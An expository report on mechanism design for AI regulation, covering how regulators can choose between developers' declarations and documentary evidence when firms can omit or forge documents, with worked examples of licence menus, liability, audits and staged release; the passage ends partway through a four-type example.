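# Regulating by reports or by evidence when firms can omit or add information

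## The regulator's problem and the two kinds of rule

The developer of a frontier AI model usually knows more about the model's risks than its regulator does. Its engineers ran the tests, including the ones that went badly, and it holds training logs, incident records, internal memos about whether to ship, and results from outside evaluators. The regulator must still decide how to treat the developer. It can ask the developer to describe its situation and act on that description, or it can base the decision on documents, so that a developer who wants the lighter treatment must produce the relevant log or test result.

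Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know more than the rule-maker and will use what they know for their own ends. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, point out that the standard theory assumes the rule-maker cannot check whether anyone is telling the truth. A smaller literature, going back to the 1980s, drops that assumption and lets people prove some of what they say. This smaller literature is the relevant one for choosing between descriptions and documents.

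### Types, outcomes and evidence

A developer's *type*, t, is everything it privately knows that matters for the decision: how dangerous the model is, what the developer wants, and what evidence it holds. Two developers with equally safe models are of different types if one kept its test logs and the other deleted them. An *outcome*, x, is what the regulator decides for the developer, such as approval, a restriction to vetted customers, a licence class or a fine. The number u(x, t) measures how much type t likes outcome x. A *plan*, f, specifies the outcome, f(t), that the regulator would like each type t to receive.

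A *report* is a statement, such as "our model gives no useful help with building a biological weapon", that any developer can file unless something stops it. *Evidence* is an item that only some types of developer can present, so presenting it rules out the others. A signed result from an outside laboratory that ran the weapons test is evidence. The set E(t) contains everything that type t can present, so an item e proves only that the developer is one of the types whose set contains e. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) illustrates this with a deed to a house. Someone who shows a deed in her own name proves that she has either owned a house or obtained a forgery. The model accounts for forgery by including the signed result in E(t) for any developer that can fake the laboratory's signature, and the result then proves less about whoever presents it.

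In an example from the same survey, someone who can play the piano can prove it by playing a sonata, but someone who can't play has no way to prove that, because a good pianist can also bang on the keys. Often only one of two opposite claims can be proved, and much of what regulators would like to know about AI developers is of the kind that can't be.

A developer can distort its file by *omission*, leaving out something it holds, such as the write-up of a failed safety test. It can also distort the file by *addition*, putting in something it did not truthfully hold, such as a log of a test that nobody ran or a stack of filler presented as a thorough evaluation. Someone may be able to do one but not the other. *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson, 2002) describes an archaeologist who may or may not have found a rare coin. If she has found it, she can either show it or omit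 it, because no court could search every hiding place, but she cannot add a coin she doesn't have.

Under a *reporting-only rule*, the outcome depends only on the report the firm files, and the regulator asks for no proof. For example, the regulator might approve any developer that declares its model to be below the risk threshold. Under an *evidence-contingent rule*, the outcome also depends on which evidence the firm presents. For example, the regulator might approve any developer that makes the declaration and attaches the signed laboratory result, and restrict the rest. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, draws a similar contrast between "non-contingent" and "evidence-contingent" mechanisms. His non-contingent mechanisms are a bit broader than reporting-only rules, because they can include messages that only some types can send.

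Several assumptions simplify the mathematics. The developer presents one item, and a folder of documents counts as one item if the developer could hand over the whole folder. Presenting an item costs nothing, which Bull and Watson defend as a good approximation when the real costs are small. The developer cannot opt out of the regime. Until a later section, the regulator also has *commitment*, meaning that it binds itself to the rule before it sees the file and then follows it. The probability of each type does not affect which plans a rule can bring about, so the model does not include probabilities yet.

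### When honesty is the best policy

A plan is *implementable* if some rule brings it about when every firm acts in its own interest. Suppose first that there is no evidence at all. The regulator asks each developer for its type and hands down f(t) to whoever says "t". This works if no type gains by posing as another:

u(f(t), t) ≥ u(f(t′), t) for every pair of types t and t′.

Economists call this condition *incentive compatibility*. Suppose one developer wants to sell to hospitals and another wants to release its model to everyone. The regulator offers a quick licence limited to vetted customers or a full licence after a year of review. The hospital developer values the quick licence at 5 and the full one at 3, while the other developer values them at 2 and 6. If the regulator wants the hospital developer to have the quick licence and the other to have the full one, it can just ask each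 developer its type, because lying would leave the first 2 points worse off and the second 4. But if the hospital developer instead valued the full licence at 7, it would claim to be the other type, and asking would no longer work even though the regulator wanted the same outcome.

The condition covers only rules that ask for the type and nothing else. A real regulator could use other methods, such as questionnaires, several rounds of correspondence, or menus of licences. Theorists don't have to check each one because of the *revelation principle*, which holds that if any rule achieves a plan, so does a rule that asks for the type and makes it optimal for the firm to answer honestly.

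Under any rule that achieves f, however elaborate, a developer of type t files some s(t). The regulator can replace that rule with one under which developers report only their type, and a developer that reports t gets the outcome s(t) would have produced under the old rule. A developer of type t that claims to be t′ then gets the outcome of s(t′). But it could have filed s(t′) under the old rule, and it filed s(t) because that served it at least as well, so it gains nothing by lying.

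In its background paper for the 2007 economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits the first version of the principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973. Several researchers extended it independently in the late 1970s, and Roger Myerson developed it further in papers of 1979, 1982 and 1986. The principle is meant to make problems tractable, not to describe real institutions. One solves a simple problem in which the regulator asks the firm "what is your type?" and then translates the solution into a rule that an agency could use.

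### How evidence disturbs the argument

That proof depends entirely on the claim that the firm "could have filed s(t′)". The claim is always true when no evidence is involved, since any firm can say anything, but it can be false when firms file evidence.

Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz (2023), in *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence*, show the failure with an example of two types and two documents, relabelled here for AI. Developer t₁ has a laboratory's signed test result for its model, e₁, and a published safety policy, e₂. Developer t₂ has only the policy. So E(t₁) = {e₁, e₂} and E(t₂) = {e₂}. The two outcomes are approval (x₁), which each developer values at 1, and restriction (x₂), which each values at 0. The regulator wants to approve t₁ and restrict t₂.

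A rule based on the document achieves this by approving any developer that presents e₁ and restricting any that presents e₂. The tested developer could present either document and chooses e₁, which gets it approved, while the untested developer can present only e₂ and is restricted.

The recipe from the proof has the regulator ask each developer for its type, approve those that answer "t₁", and restrict those that answer "t₂". The untested developer answers "t₁" and gets its approval. Turning the rule into a question about types removed the one feature that had kept the untested developer out, and let it make a claim that it could not make before. Asking developers for their types therefore cannot achieve a plan that some other rule achieves, which the revelation principle was supposed to make impossible.

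The repair uses an old observation by John Harsanyi, one of the founders of the theory of games with private information. Saying that a player cannot make a certain move is equivalent, for the purposes of the theory, to saying that the player can make it but would suffer so badly that it never will. So let an outcome consist of two things, the regulator's decision x and the evidence e that the developer presents with it, and define a new payoff:

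U(x, e | t) = u(x, t) if e is in E(t), and −c otherwise,

where c is a large number, say 10. The regulator again asks for the type, but now the answer "t₁" leads to the pair (approval, e₁) and the answer "t₂" to the pair (restriction, e₂). An untested developer that answers "t₁" has committed itself to presenting a document it does not have, and its payoff is −10. If it answers honestly it gets 0. The tested developer gets 1 for honesty and 0 for lying. Both tell the truth, and the revelation principle holds again.

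The −10 is a bookkeeping device that represents an impossibility, not a fine. Strausz compares it to someone with ten dollars in his pocket who claims to have twenty. He can make the claim, but he cannot take twenty dollars out of the pocket. The repaired rule makes approval conditional on e₁, so it is an evidence-contingent rule and does not help a regulator who collects only declarations.

What the repair does provide is a test that works for any number of types. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz prove that a plan f is implementable, leaving lotteries aside, if and only if the regulator can assign to each type t an item e(t) from that type's own set in such a way that

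u(f(t), t) ≥ u(f(t′), t) whenever e(t′) is in E(t).

This version assumes that the regulator can hold each firm to the item assigned to it, a power covered in its own section. The inequality is the old incentive compatibility condition, but the word "whenever" limits it to cases where a type holds the document it would need to pose as another. Each document a type lacks therefore removes one constraint from the regulator's problem.

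### Forty years of the problem

Green and Laffont (1986) opened the subject with *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*. In their model, the messages a person can send depend on who that person is, and they identified exactly when the revelation principle still holds. Their limits apply to statements, not documents. Bull and Watson (2007) added documents to support the statements and treated presenting a document as a decision that only its holder can make. Deneckere and Severinov (2008), in *Mechanism design with partial state verifiability*, studied people who cannot send every combination of the messages they have, and found that one round of filing may then no longer be enough. Strausz set out the repair described above in 2017. He and Schweighofer-Kodritsch rebuilt it in 2023 on Myerson's 1982 framework, which covers people's actions as well as their information, so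 that presenting a document becomes one more action. The most recent version, Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz (2025), keeps that approach. Others have since studied more complicated evidence. Ball and Kattwinkel study tests that a firm passes only with some probability, and Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026), in *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence*, study evidence that someone has to go out and find.

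### When do the two kinds of rule achieve the same plans?

The rest of this report addresses this question. The answer depends on what evidence firms hold, what they want, and what powers the regulator has. We can answer it in full for the example with two developers, because two types and two outcomes allow only four plans.

| Plan | Reporting-only rule | Evidence-contingent rule |
|---|---|---|
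| Approve both | achieves it | achieves it |
| Restrict both | achieves it | achieves it |
| Approve only the developer that holds e₁ | fails | achieves it |
| Approve only the developer that lacks e₁ | fails | fails |

The reporting-only column is easy to check because both developers want approval. If any declaration leads to approval, both will file it, and the rule will treat them alike. Evidence adds only the third plan to those the regulator can carry out.

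The two kinds of rule give the same result on the other three plans. Both succeed on the first two, so requiring documents adds nothing. Both fail on the last, which approves only the developer without e₁, because the developer that holds e₁ can leave it out, present the safety policy, and look just like the other one. This hardly matters if e₁ is a reassuring test result, since nobody would want that plan. But if e₁ is the record of a test in which the model gave real help with a weapon, any sensible regulator would choose that plan, and demanding documents would work no better than asking for declarations. A finding that the two kinds of rule are equivalent therefore doesn't show that either one works.

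Small changes to the set-up can change the entries in both columns. If the developer with the alarming result could not omit it, and so could present only e₁, an evidence-contingent rule would achieve the last plan too. In the case of the reassuring result, suppose the untested developer could not file the declaration "we passed the test", perhaps because the form asks for a certificate number that the laboratory issues and the regulator's software checks. The declaration would then show that a developer had passed, as the document does, and a reporting-only rule would achieve the third plan. The *imitation relation*, as the term is used here, specifies which types can file what an honest firm of another type would file, and Green and Laffont's theorem is about the shape of this relation.

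## What evidence adds to a report that anyone could file

Incentive compatibility requires one inequality for each lie that some type could tell, so three types give six inequalities and ten give ninety. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) starts from this standard set-up, with the regulator as the designer and model providers as the agents who report their types. As the previous section showed, requiring documents removes the inequalities for lies that the liar has no document to support.

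Suppose developer A has an outside laboratory's evaluation and an internal test log, B has only a log, and C has neither. Each values a full licence at 2, a limited one at 1 and a refusal at 0. The regulator wants to give A the full licence, give B the limited one and refuse C, so it requires the evaluation for the full licence and the log for the limited one.

| Lie | Payoff from honesty | Payoff from the lie | Can the liar present the item? |
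|---|---|---|---|
| A poses as B | 2 | 1 | yes |
| A poses as C | 2 | 0 | yes |
| B poses as A | 1 | 2 | no |
| B poses as C | 1 | 0 | yes |
| C poses as A | 0 | 2 | no |
| C poses as B | 0 | 1 | no |

Firms would gain from three of the lies, which are exactly the three they can't document. A rule that relies only on reports has to satisfy all six inequalities, and it fails the three for those lies. For any given plan, reports work as well as documents exactly when every inequality that requiring documents removes would have held anyway.

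The deletions depend on both what the regulator asks for and what firms hold. If the regulator gave the limited licence to anyone who filed, C would take it, whereas requiring the log would keep C out. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz describe such a rule as a menu. Each entry pairs an outcome with an item of evidence, and a firm picks its favourite among the entries whose item it holds. They compare the role of evidence to that of prices on a monopolist's menu. Under a reporting-only rule, any firm can choose any entry, so the regulator can sort firms only if they want different outcomes.

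### When every firm wants the same thing

Suppose all firms rank the outcomes in the same order. Type t must like its own outcome f(t) at least as much as f(s), or it would pose as s, and s must like f(s) at least as much as f(t). Since both types have the same ranking, they must find the two outcomes equally good. This holds for every pair of types, so a regulator relying on reports alone can carry out only plans whose outcomes firms find equally good. The regulator can still vary things that no firm cares about, such as which office handles the file.

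This is a problem for a regulator that collects declarations and then approves or restricts, because nearly every developer would prefer approval. The regulator can do more with declarations when its decisions differ in several respects, such as speed, scope and liability, since firms may trade these off differently. But the best rule is then harder to design. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) shows that when types have different preferences, finding the best truthful rule without lotteries is NP-hard even with three outcomes. This means that no known method is sure to find the rule quickly when there are many types.

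### A licence menu that needs no documents

Suppose a regulator offers two licences. The fast one is worth 5 to any developer but makes the developer liable for any harm its model causes. The slow one is worth 2 and carries no liability. A careful developer expects liability of 1 and a careless one expects 6.

The careful developer would get 5 − 1 = 4 from the fast licence and 2 from the slow one, so it chooses the fast one. The careless developer chooses the slow licence, because the fast one would give it 5 − 6 = −1. Neither gains by posing as the other, so the regulator can tell them apart by their choices without seeing any documents. More generally, developers choose the fast licence if they expect liability below 3 and the slow one if they expect more.

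The two developers value speed equally. They rank the licences differently only because a court is more likely to see harm from the careless developer's model later and make that developer pay. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, a 2026 paper on contracts for AI agents, uses "verification" for limits on which claims a party can substantiate, and "monitoring" for technologies that generate evidence about hidden characteristics or behaviour. The licence menu needs no verification, but without monitoring it would not separate the two developers.

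Later observation can also help keep forecasts honest. *Distributionally Robust Contract Design with Deferred Inspection* (2025) gives the example of a town selling land to a firm that plans to build a factory. The firm bids with a forecast of its profit and must share its operating data once the factory is running. The town can use a reward to encourage an honest forecast over an inflated one.

So how much later observation does the licence menu need? Suppose an accident does damage of 100, and that it happens with probability 1% if the developer is careful and 6% if it is careless. Let K, at most 100, be the amount the developer can actually pay, and let q be the chance that a court traces the harm to it. Expected liability is then 0.01qK for the careful developer and 0.06qK for the careless one. The careless developer prefers the slow licence only if

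5 − 0.06qK ≤ 2, or qK ≥ 50.

Limited liability caps K because claimants can't reach the shareholders' own wealth. If the company has 40 to lose and courts trace every accident, the careless developer expects to pay 2.4. That is less than the 2.6 the fast licence is worth to it, so both developers take the fast licence. A developer that expects to be bankrupt before the claims arrive has a K close to zero.

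Harms that courts can't trace have the same effect. A fraud victim may never learn which company's model wrote the message. If courts trace one accident in three, a careless developer with plenty of money expects to pay 2, less than the 3 that the fast licence is worth to it. Smaller weaknesses also add up. If a developer has 70 to lose and a 70% chance of being traced, qK is 49, which is slightly too low.

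The regulator can separate the two developers again by changing the menu. When K is 40, the fast licence is worth 4.6 to the careful developer and 2.6 to the careless one, so offering a slow licence worth 3.5 would work. But the two valuations differ by only 0.05qK. As qK falls towards zero, the developers come to rank every menu alike, and no choice of licences can sort them. If courts catch one case in three, tripling the damages to compensate doesn't help when the developer can't pay them.

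Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find a similar weakness in a model where a developer cannot be charged more for harm than its sales revenue in the same period. Charging for harm after the fact then does not lead to the socially best release decisions, even if the developer and society agree about the risks. Guerreiro et al. also argue that the case for acting before release is stronger when harms are hard to measure or to attribute to one developer.

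### Which false reports need checking

A regulator that can use neither liability nor fees has to check reports, and it would like to check as few as possible. *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo, 2019) shows which false reports it can ignore. The paper calls a type s *harmless* for a firm of type t if the firm would gain nothing by reporting s, so that u(f(t), t) ≥ u(f(s), t), where f is the regulator's plan and u is the firm's payoff. To make a plan work, the regulator must be able to catch every false report that is not harmless, and no others. If the same checks have to serve a whole family of plans, the regulator can safely ignore a false report only if it is harmless under every plan in the family.

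The plans studied are those that would work if the regulator could charge for outcomes. With two outcomes, the regulator only needs to check for exaggeration. Suppose it wants to reserve fast review for developers that gain more than 3 from it. A fee of 3 would do this, but without the fee, a developer that gains 2 will claim to gain 4. The regulator can ignore developers that understate their gain, since they can only lose their place.

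With three outcomes, catching overstatement is no longer enough. Ceppi and colleagues discuss an earlier example in which a government auctions business licences for cities and can check whether a winner has the stock it claimed to want to sell. This check prevents overbidding, which is enough if each company wants one particular set of cities, but not if companies may be interested in two sets.

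Suppose an AI developer values a limited licence at 8 and a full one at 10, and the regulator wants the outcome that prices of 1 and 4 would have produced. At those prices the developer would choose the limited licence, for a net gain of 7 rather than 6. Without prices it prefers the full one, so it claims values of 3 and 7, which would have made the full licence the better buy, by 3 to 2. Because the developer has understated both values, checking for overstatement would not reveal the lie. The regulator also has to check the difference between the two values, which the developer has inflated from 2 to 4. It therefore needs three checks, one on each value and one on the difference, and these are enough however many types of developer there are.

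Checks that catch only large lies can add little to a report. Suppose developers have risk scores from 1 to 10, all of them want lenient treatment, and the regulator can detect only claims that are off by more than one point. A developer at 5 can claim to be at 4, so a rule that keeps developers honest must treat it at least as well as a developer at 4. The same goes for 4 and 3, and so on down to 1. The regulator could catch a 5 posing as a 1, but this doesn't help, because preventing the small lies already requires treating the 5 at least as well as the 1. Ceppi and colleagues give a geometric version of this argument, in which a firm right at a cut-off can profit from an arbitrarily small lie. *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (2015) describes some earlier work as showing that partial verification is "essentially useless" for designing truthful rules.

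That conclusion depends on requiring truthful reports. If a regulator gave lenient treatment only to developers claiming a score of 1, those at 1 and 2 would receive it, since a developer at 2 can claim a 1, but those at 3 would not. This rule separates the developers at 3 from the others by letting those at 2 lie. Green and Laffont's theorem identifies when a regulator can ignore such rules.

If the regulator chooses at random among rules that are each truthful, the list of harmless reports stays the same. The list becomes much shorter if honesty has to be the firm's best choice only on average over the lottery. With at least three outcomes and no ties, the only harmless reports are then those that shrink all of the firm's value differences by one common factor, or reverse them. The developer with values of 8 and 10, and 0 for a refusal, could harmlessly claim 4 and 5. A claim of 5 and 6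 would pass the three checks above, but the developer would gain from it under some lottery. A regulator that wants to use such lotteries freely therefore has to verify almost everything.

In practice a regulator starts from a file and asks which other types of firm might have sent it. Ceppi and colleagues take the same approach. The regulator must rule out at least the types that would gain from sending the file under every plan in the family, and at most those that would gain under at least one plan. A regulator that has settled on a single plan may need fewer checks than this upper bound suggests.

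### Fryer's two tracks

The economist Roland Fryer, in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a *Wall Street Journal* article of March 2026, proposes a menu for AI developers. He argues that regulators often can't see a developer's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and that developers exploit this. Rules that demand the same paperwork from everyone don't make a safe developer behave any differently from a dangerous one. (This seems too strong for incident reports, which do tell a regulator something if developers file them honestly.)

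His alternative lets each developer choose between two tracks. A developer can get lighter compliance requirements in return for full transparency to a certified auditor. Or it can keep its secrets and face strict liability, paying for harm even if it was not at fault, with penalties set to match the cost to society. Safe developers should choose the auditor and risky ones liability.

This reverses the pattern in the licence example, where the careful developer accepted liability. Strict liability is expensive for a careless developer, so it will choose that track only if the audit would be even more expensive. Suppose expected liability is again 1 for the careful developer and 6 for the careless one, and the audit track costs 0.5, plus a further 10 if the auditor finds a hidden danger. The careful developer chooses the audit and pays 0.5. The careless one avoids the audit only if the auditor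 has at least a 55% chance of catching it. At 40%, the audit track costs it 4.5 on average, less than its expected liability of 6, so it chooses the audit too and gets the lighter compliance.

Fryer's menu therefore relies on evidence on both tracks. An auditor has to find the danger on one, and a court has to observe the harm and trace it to the developer on the other. If courts trace only one accident in four, expected liability falls to 0.25 for the careful developer and 1.5 for the careless one. With an auditor that catches 55% of dangers, both then choose liability over the audit. Random inspections, covered in a later section, might make the auditor cheaper. The proposal also assumes that developers know how risky they are, but a start-up that is still learning how its system behaves may not know which track suits it.

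### Staged release

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, nobody knows how harmful a new AI system is. The developer can first release it to a limited number of users, and everyone sees what happens before the decision on wider release. Developers differ in how optimistic they are, and the regulator can't observe their beliefs.

Billing the developer for the harm it caused would be enough if the developer and society held the same beliefs. But an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too widely, just as a careless developer would take the fast licence if it sincerely expected liability of 1. The regulator could instead tax the developer for the harm the regulator expects, with a correction for the developer's optimism. But it would have to ask developers what they believe, and they would pretend to be pessimistic to lower the tax.

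The regulator does better with a limit on the number of users. Let κ be the number of test users that guarantees an informative result. A test on μ users, where μ is below κ, is informative with probability (μ/κ)^α, with α between 0 and 1. If the system looks too risky for immediate full release, the best limit is

κ(αr)^(1/(1−α)), or κ if that is smaller.

Here r compares the value of what might be learned from the test with the harm of exposing people to the system, both judged by society's beliefs and scaled by the size of the population relative to κ. With κ at one million, α = ½ and r = 1, the limit is 250,000 users, and the test has an even chance of being informative. A developer that put r at 2 would want to test on the full million. After an informative test, the regulator approves full release if the expected benefits now exceed the expected harms. Otherwise, or if the test was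 uninformative, it orders the developer to withdraw the system.

Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this policy reaches the social optimum without the regulator learning what the developer believes. The socially best limit depends on society's beliefs, not the developer's, so the regulator gives every belief type the same limit, and no developer can gain by misreporting its beliefs. Every developer in the model wants to test on more people than allowed, so each tests on exactly as many as the limit allows. This last step assumes that no developer is more pessimistic than society, because a limit can't make a reluctant developer run a larger test.

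The result covers only developers whose private information is an opinion about the risk, which the regulator doesn't need. According to the paper, the beta test produces information that neither side had before and isn't meant to screen developers. A developer that already holds alarming test results is outside the model. The benefit of learning is also outside the model if the release can't be undone, as when a developer publishes model weights. The regulator then approves or forbids release based on what it expects at the start.

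Developers and governments restricted releases in 2026. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos in April as an example of the kind of test they mean. The American government's interventions resembled their theoretical model less. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks.

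In the model, what happens next depends only on the test result, which is the harm observed among the first users. This result is public by assumption, and the developer can't hide or alter it. In a real beta test, the developer would usually hold the incident logs, and the regulator might see only those the developer chose to hand over.

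## Firms that omit, firms that add, and firms that can do either

A developer that keeps its own incident logs may be able to withhold entries, invent them, or do both, and what a regulator can learn from the logs depends on which of these the developer can do. A file can be treated as a set of documents, and a firm's *honest file* contains exactly the documents it truthfully holds. For example, a developer with a passed safety evaluation, a, and a serious incident on record, b, has the honest file {a, b}. Firm A can pose as firm B if it can turn its own honest file into B's. The imitation relation is the set of all such pairs (A, B).

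Two firms may hold the same documents but want different things. In that case, the file needs a line where the firm states what it wants. Any firm can write anything there, so the line never prevents one firm from posing as another.

The table lists six assumptions about what firms can do to their files. A relation is *transitive* if, whenever A can pose as B and B can pose as C, A can also pose as C.

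| What firms can do | A can pose as B when | Transitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Omit only | B's file is part of A's | yes |
| Add only | A's file is part of B's | yes |
| Omit documents on one list and forge those on another | everything A must drop is on the omission list, and everything it must add is on the forgery list | yes |
| Omit and forge anything | always | yes |
| Cut the file or pad it, but not both | either file is part of the other | no |
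| Make at most k edits | the files differ in at most k documents | no |

A developer can omit evaluations but not add them if an outside laboratory signs them all. This relation is transitive, because if C's file is part of B's and B's is part of A's, then C's is part of A's. A developer can add incidents but not omit them if its incidents go straight into a public register, since it can report one that never happened but can't remove a real one. The same argument applies with the order of inclusion reversed.

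Most real files contain some documents that the firm can omit and others that it can forge. Suppose A can pose as B and B can pose as C. Any document that A holds and C lacks must be on the omission list, because either B holds it and has to drop it to pose as C, or B lacks it and A has to drop it to pose as B. By the same reasoning, any document that C holds and A lacks is on the forgery list. A can therefore make all the changes at once and pose as C directly. This proof covers the first four rows of the table, because each row corresponds to a choice of the two lists. For example, when firms can omit and forge anything, every document is on both lists.

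The proof fails in the last two rows because what a firm can do to one document depends on what it has done to the others. A firm holding {a} can add b to submit {a, b}, and a firm holding {a, b} can remove a to submit {b}. But the firm holding {a} can't submit {b} without both adding b and removing a, which takes two edits. The risk scores in the previous section had the same problem, since a developer could misreport its score by one point but not by two.

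A limit of this kind does no harm if no developer holds both a and b. Without that middle firm, those two arrows disappear and the relation is transitive again.

### What a document is good for

If every firm wants approval and the regulator wants firms to send their honest files, the regulator must treat a firm at least as well as any other that the firm can pose as. Suppose firms can omit documents on one list and forge those on another, and two firms differ only in whether they hold one particular document.

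| What firms can do to the document | What an honest rule requires | How the regulator can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Omit it but not forge it | treat the holder at least as well | reward firms that show it |
| Forge it but not omit it | treat the holder no better | penalise firms that have it |
| Both | treat the two firms alike | not at all |
| Neither | nothing | either way |

A laboratory's signed pass belongs in the first row, so a regulator can reward it. The public incident register belongs in the second. A regulator can base penalties on it even though firms could add false entries, because no firm wants to invent an incident that counts against it. The alarming test record from the first section is also in the first row, so the regulator couldn't penalise the developer for holding it.

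If firms can omit and forge everything, every document is in the third row. Every firm can then pose as every other, so documents remove none of the inequalities. An evidence-contingent rule achieves the same as a reporting-only rule, which is nothing useful when all firms want approval. A regulator would do better to look for documents that are harder to fake than to settle for declarations.

### The nested range condition

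In the previous section, a regulator separated developers by letting some of them lie. Green and Laffont worked out when a regulator can ignore rules of that sort. Let M(t) be the set of types that type t can pose as, counting itself. Their *nested range condition* requires that

if t′ is in M(t), then M(t′) ⊆ M(t).

If firm A can pose as firm B, it can therefore also pose as any firm that B can pose as. This is transitivity expressed in sets, and *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* uses transitivity to state the result.

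In Green and Laffont's model, a rule assigns an outcome to each type's honest file, and each firm sends the one it likes best among those it can produce. A rule is honest if every firm does best by sending its own file. Green and Laffont prove that honest rules can achieve every plan that any rule on these files can achieve, whatever firms' preferences are, if and only if the relation is nested.

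To prove the "if" part, suppose the relation is nested and some rule achieves the plan f. Under that rule, type t sends some file s(t), perhaps not its own, and receives f(t). The regulator can instead use a new rule that gives f(t) to whoever sends t's honest file. Suppose t can pose as t′. Since t′ can send s(t′), nestedness implies that t can too. But t chose s(t) under the original rule, so it likes f(t) at least as much as f(t′) and gains nothing by posing as t′ under the new rule.

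This is the proof of the revelation principle again, with the nested range condition restoring the step that evidence had broken.

For the "only if" part, suppose the relation isn't nested. Then there are types A, B and C such that A can pose as B and B can pose as C, but A can't pose as C. Suppose also that every firm wants approval and the regulator approves only C's file. B will pose as C, so B and C are approved but A isn't. To get the same result with honest reports, the regulator would have to approve B's file, but then A would pose as B and be approved too. So at least one plan is achievable only by a rule that has B misreport.

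The phrase "whatever firms' preferences are" matters because the honest rule would work in this example if A didn't want approval. A regulator with one plan and some knowledge of what firms want may lose nothing by insisting on honest files, even when the relation isn't nested.

The theorem compares honest rules with other rules that use the same files. It doesn't show that a regulator could drop the documents and collect declarations instead. If anyone can make any declaration, the imitation relation is different, because every firm can pose as any other. The theorem does apply to a reporting-only rule if something limits who can make which declaration, such as the requirement for a laboratory's certificate number on the form in the first section. If the resulting relation is nested, the regulator can take the declarations at face value and do at least as well as it would by interpreting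 them in any other way.

### One edit

Suppose each developer holds {a}, {a, b} or {b}, where a is again the passed evaluation and b is the serious incident. Each developer can make only one edit to its file, perhaps because a bigger change would need too many employees to keep quiet.

| Developer holds | Can it send {a}? | Can it send {a, b}? | Can it send {b}? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | yes | yes, by adding b | no |
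| {a, b} | yes, by omitting b | yes | yes, by omitting a |
| {b} | no | yes, by adding a | yes |

All three want approval. The regulator wants to approve the two developers that passed the evaluation and restrict the one that didn't.

A rule that approves anyone whose file contains the evaluation fails, because the developer holding {b} forges a and sends {a, b}.

Now suppose the regulator approves only the file {a}. The developer holding {a} sends it, and the developer holding {a, b} deletes its incident record and sends the same file. The developer holding {b} would have to both forge the evaluation and delete the incident record, but it can make only one edit, so the regulator restricts it. The regulator doesn't care whether the record is clean, but requiring a clean one carries out its plan because the untested developer can't delete the incident record and still forge an evaluation.

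The example works the same way if developers can cut or pad their files but not both. But the regulator has then told a developer with a serious incident to destroy the record of it, a drawback the model leaves out. A regulator that also wanted incident records so that it could warn other developers would probably not think this worthwhile.

Green and Laffont's counterexample has the same structure. In Strausz's account, the first of three types can pose as the second and the second as the third, while the third can send only its own file. All three prefer the same outcome, and the plan gives it to the second and third types. The rule that works gives that outcome only to a firm that sends the third type's file, so the second type has to misreport to get it.

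Strausz extends this example in a way that carries over to the one-edit case. Suppose two offices supervise approved developers, and developers don't care which office they get. The regulator wants to send the developer holding {a} to the northern office and the one holding {a, b} to the southern one. No rule based on the file alone can do this while keeping the third developer out, because both approved developers have to send {a}. But the regulator can add a box to the form that asks the developer to choose an office. This carries out the plan because no developer has a reason to choose the wrong office. When the relation is nested, the box adds nothing, because the regulator can already tell the two developers apart by their honest files.

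Strausz says that the relation is naturally nested in many practical settings. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, suggest that this condition may be too restrictive, and study rules that don't require truthful reports. The six cases suggest that the condition holds when a firm's ability to tamper with one document doesn't depend on its tampering elsewhere, and tends to fail when time, money or the risk of suspicion limits the total amount of tampering. I expect such limits to be common, since a firm that could plausibly fake one log often couldn't fake a hundred consistent ones.

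Kephart and Conitzer (2021), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, extend the conditions to lies that are costly instead of impossible. They also cover signals that don't correspond directly to types, and work out when a regulator can settle in advance which signal each type should send. A later section covers firms that can raise a test score at a cost.

### Proving everything at once

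So far each type has had an honest file with its name on it. In the more general model from the first section, type t can present any item in a set E(t), and no item need have any special connection with t. The condition that does similar work there is *normality*. It requires every type t to have an item e*(t) such that

e*(t) is in E(t′) exactly when E(t) ⊆ E(t′).

Only types that can present everything t can present are able to present e*(t), so t proves as much by presenting e*(t) alone as by presenting all its evidence.

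Ben-Porath and colleagues extend their piano example to show how normality can fail. Of four people, one can't play, one plays only classical music, one plays only blues, and one plays both. There is time for only one piece. A sonata proves that the player is either the classical pianist or the versatile one, and a blues number proves that she is either the blues pianist or the versatile one. No single piece proves that the player is the versatile pianist, so normality fails. If there were time for two pieces, she could prove it by playing one of each, and normality would hold.

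The developer holding {a, b} in the one-edit example is in the same position as the versatile pianist. Sending {a} would rule out the developer holding {b}, and sending {b} would rule out the developer holding {a}, but the developer holding {a, b} can send only one file. Its honest file, {a, b}, rules out neither, because both of the others can forge the item they lack and send the same file.

A regulator with time to reproduce only one of a developer's many evaluations creates this problem for itself. It can recover some of the lost information by fixing an order for the evaluations. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a 1990 model by Fishman and Hagerty in which a seller can prove the quality of just one attribute of a product. If the buyer expects to see the first good attribute on a known list, a seller who shows the fourth in effect admits that the first three are bad, so sellers show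 the earliest good attribute they have. The buyer learns more this way than from a good attribute that the seller picks at random.

The nested range condition is stronger than normality. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz show this with four types and four items:

| Type | Items it can present |
|---|---|
| 1 | e₁, e₂, e₄ |
| 2 | e₁, e₂, e₄ |
| 3 | e₁, e₃, e₄ |
| 4 | e₁, e₄ |

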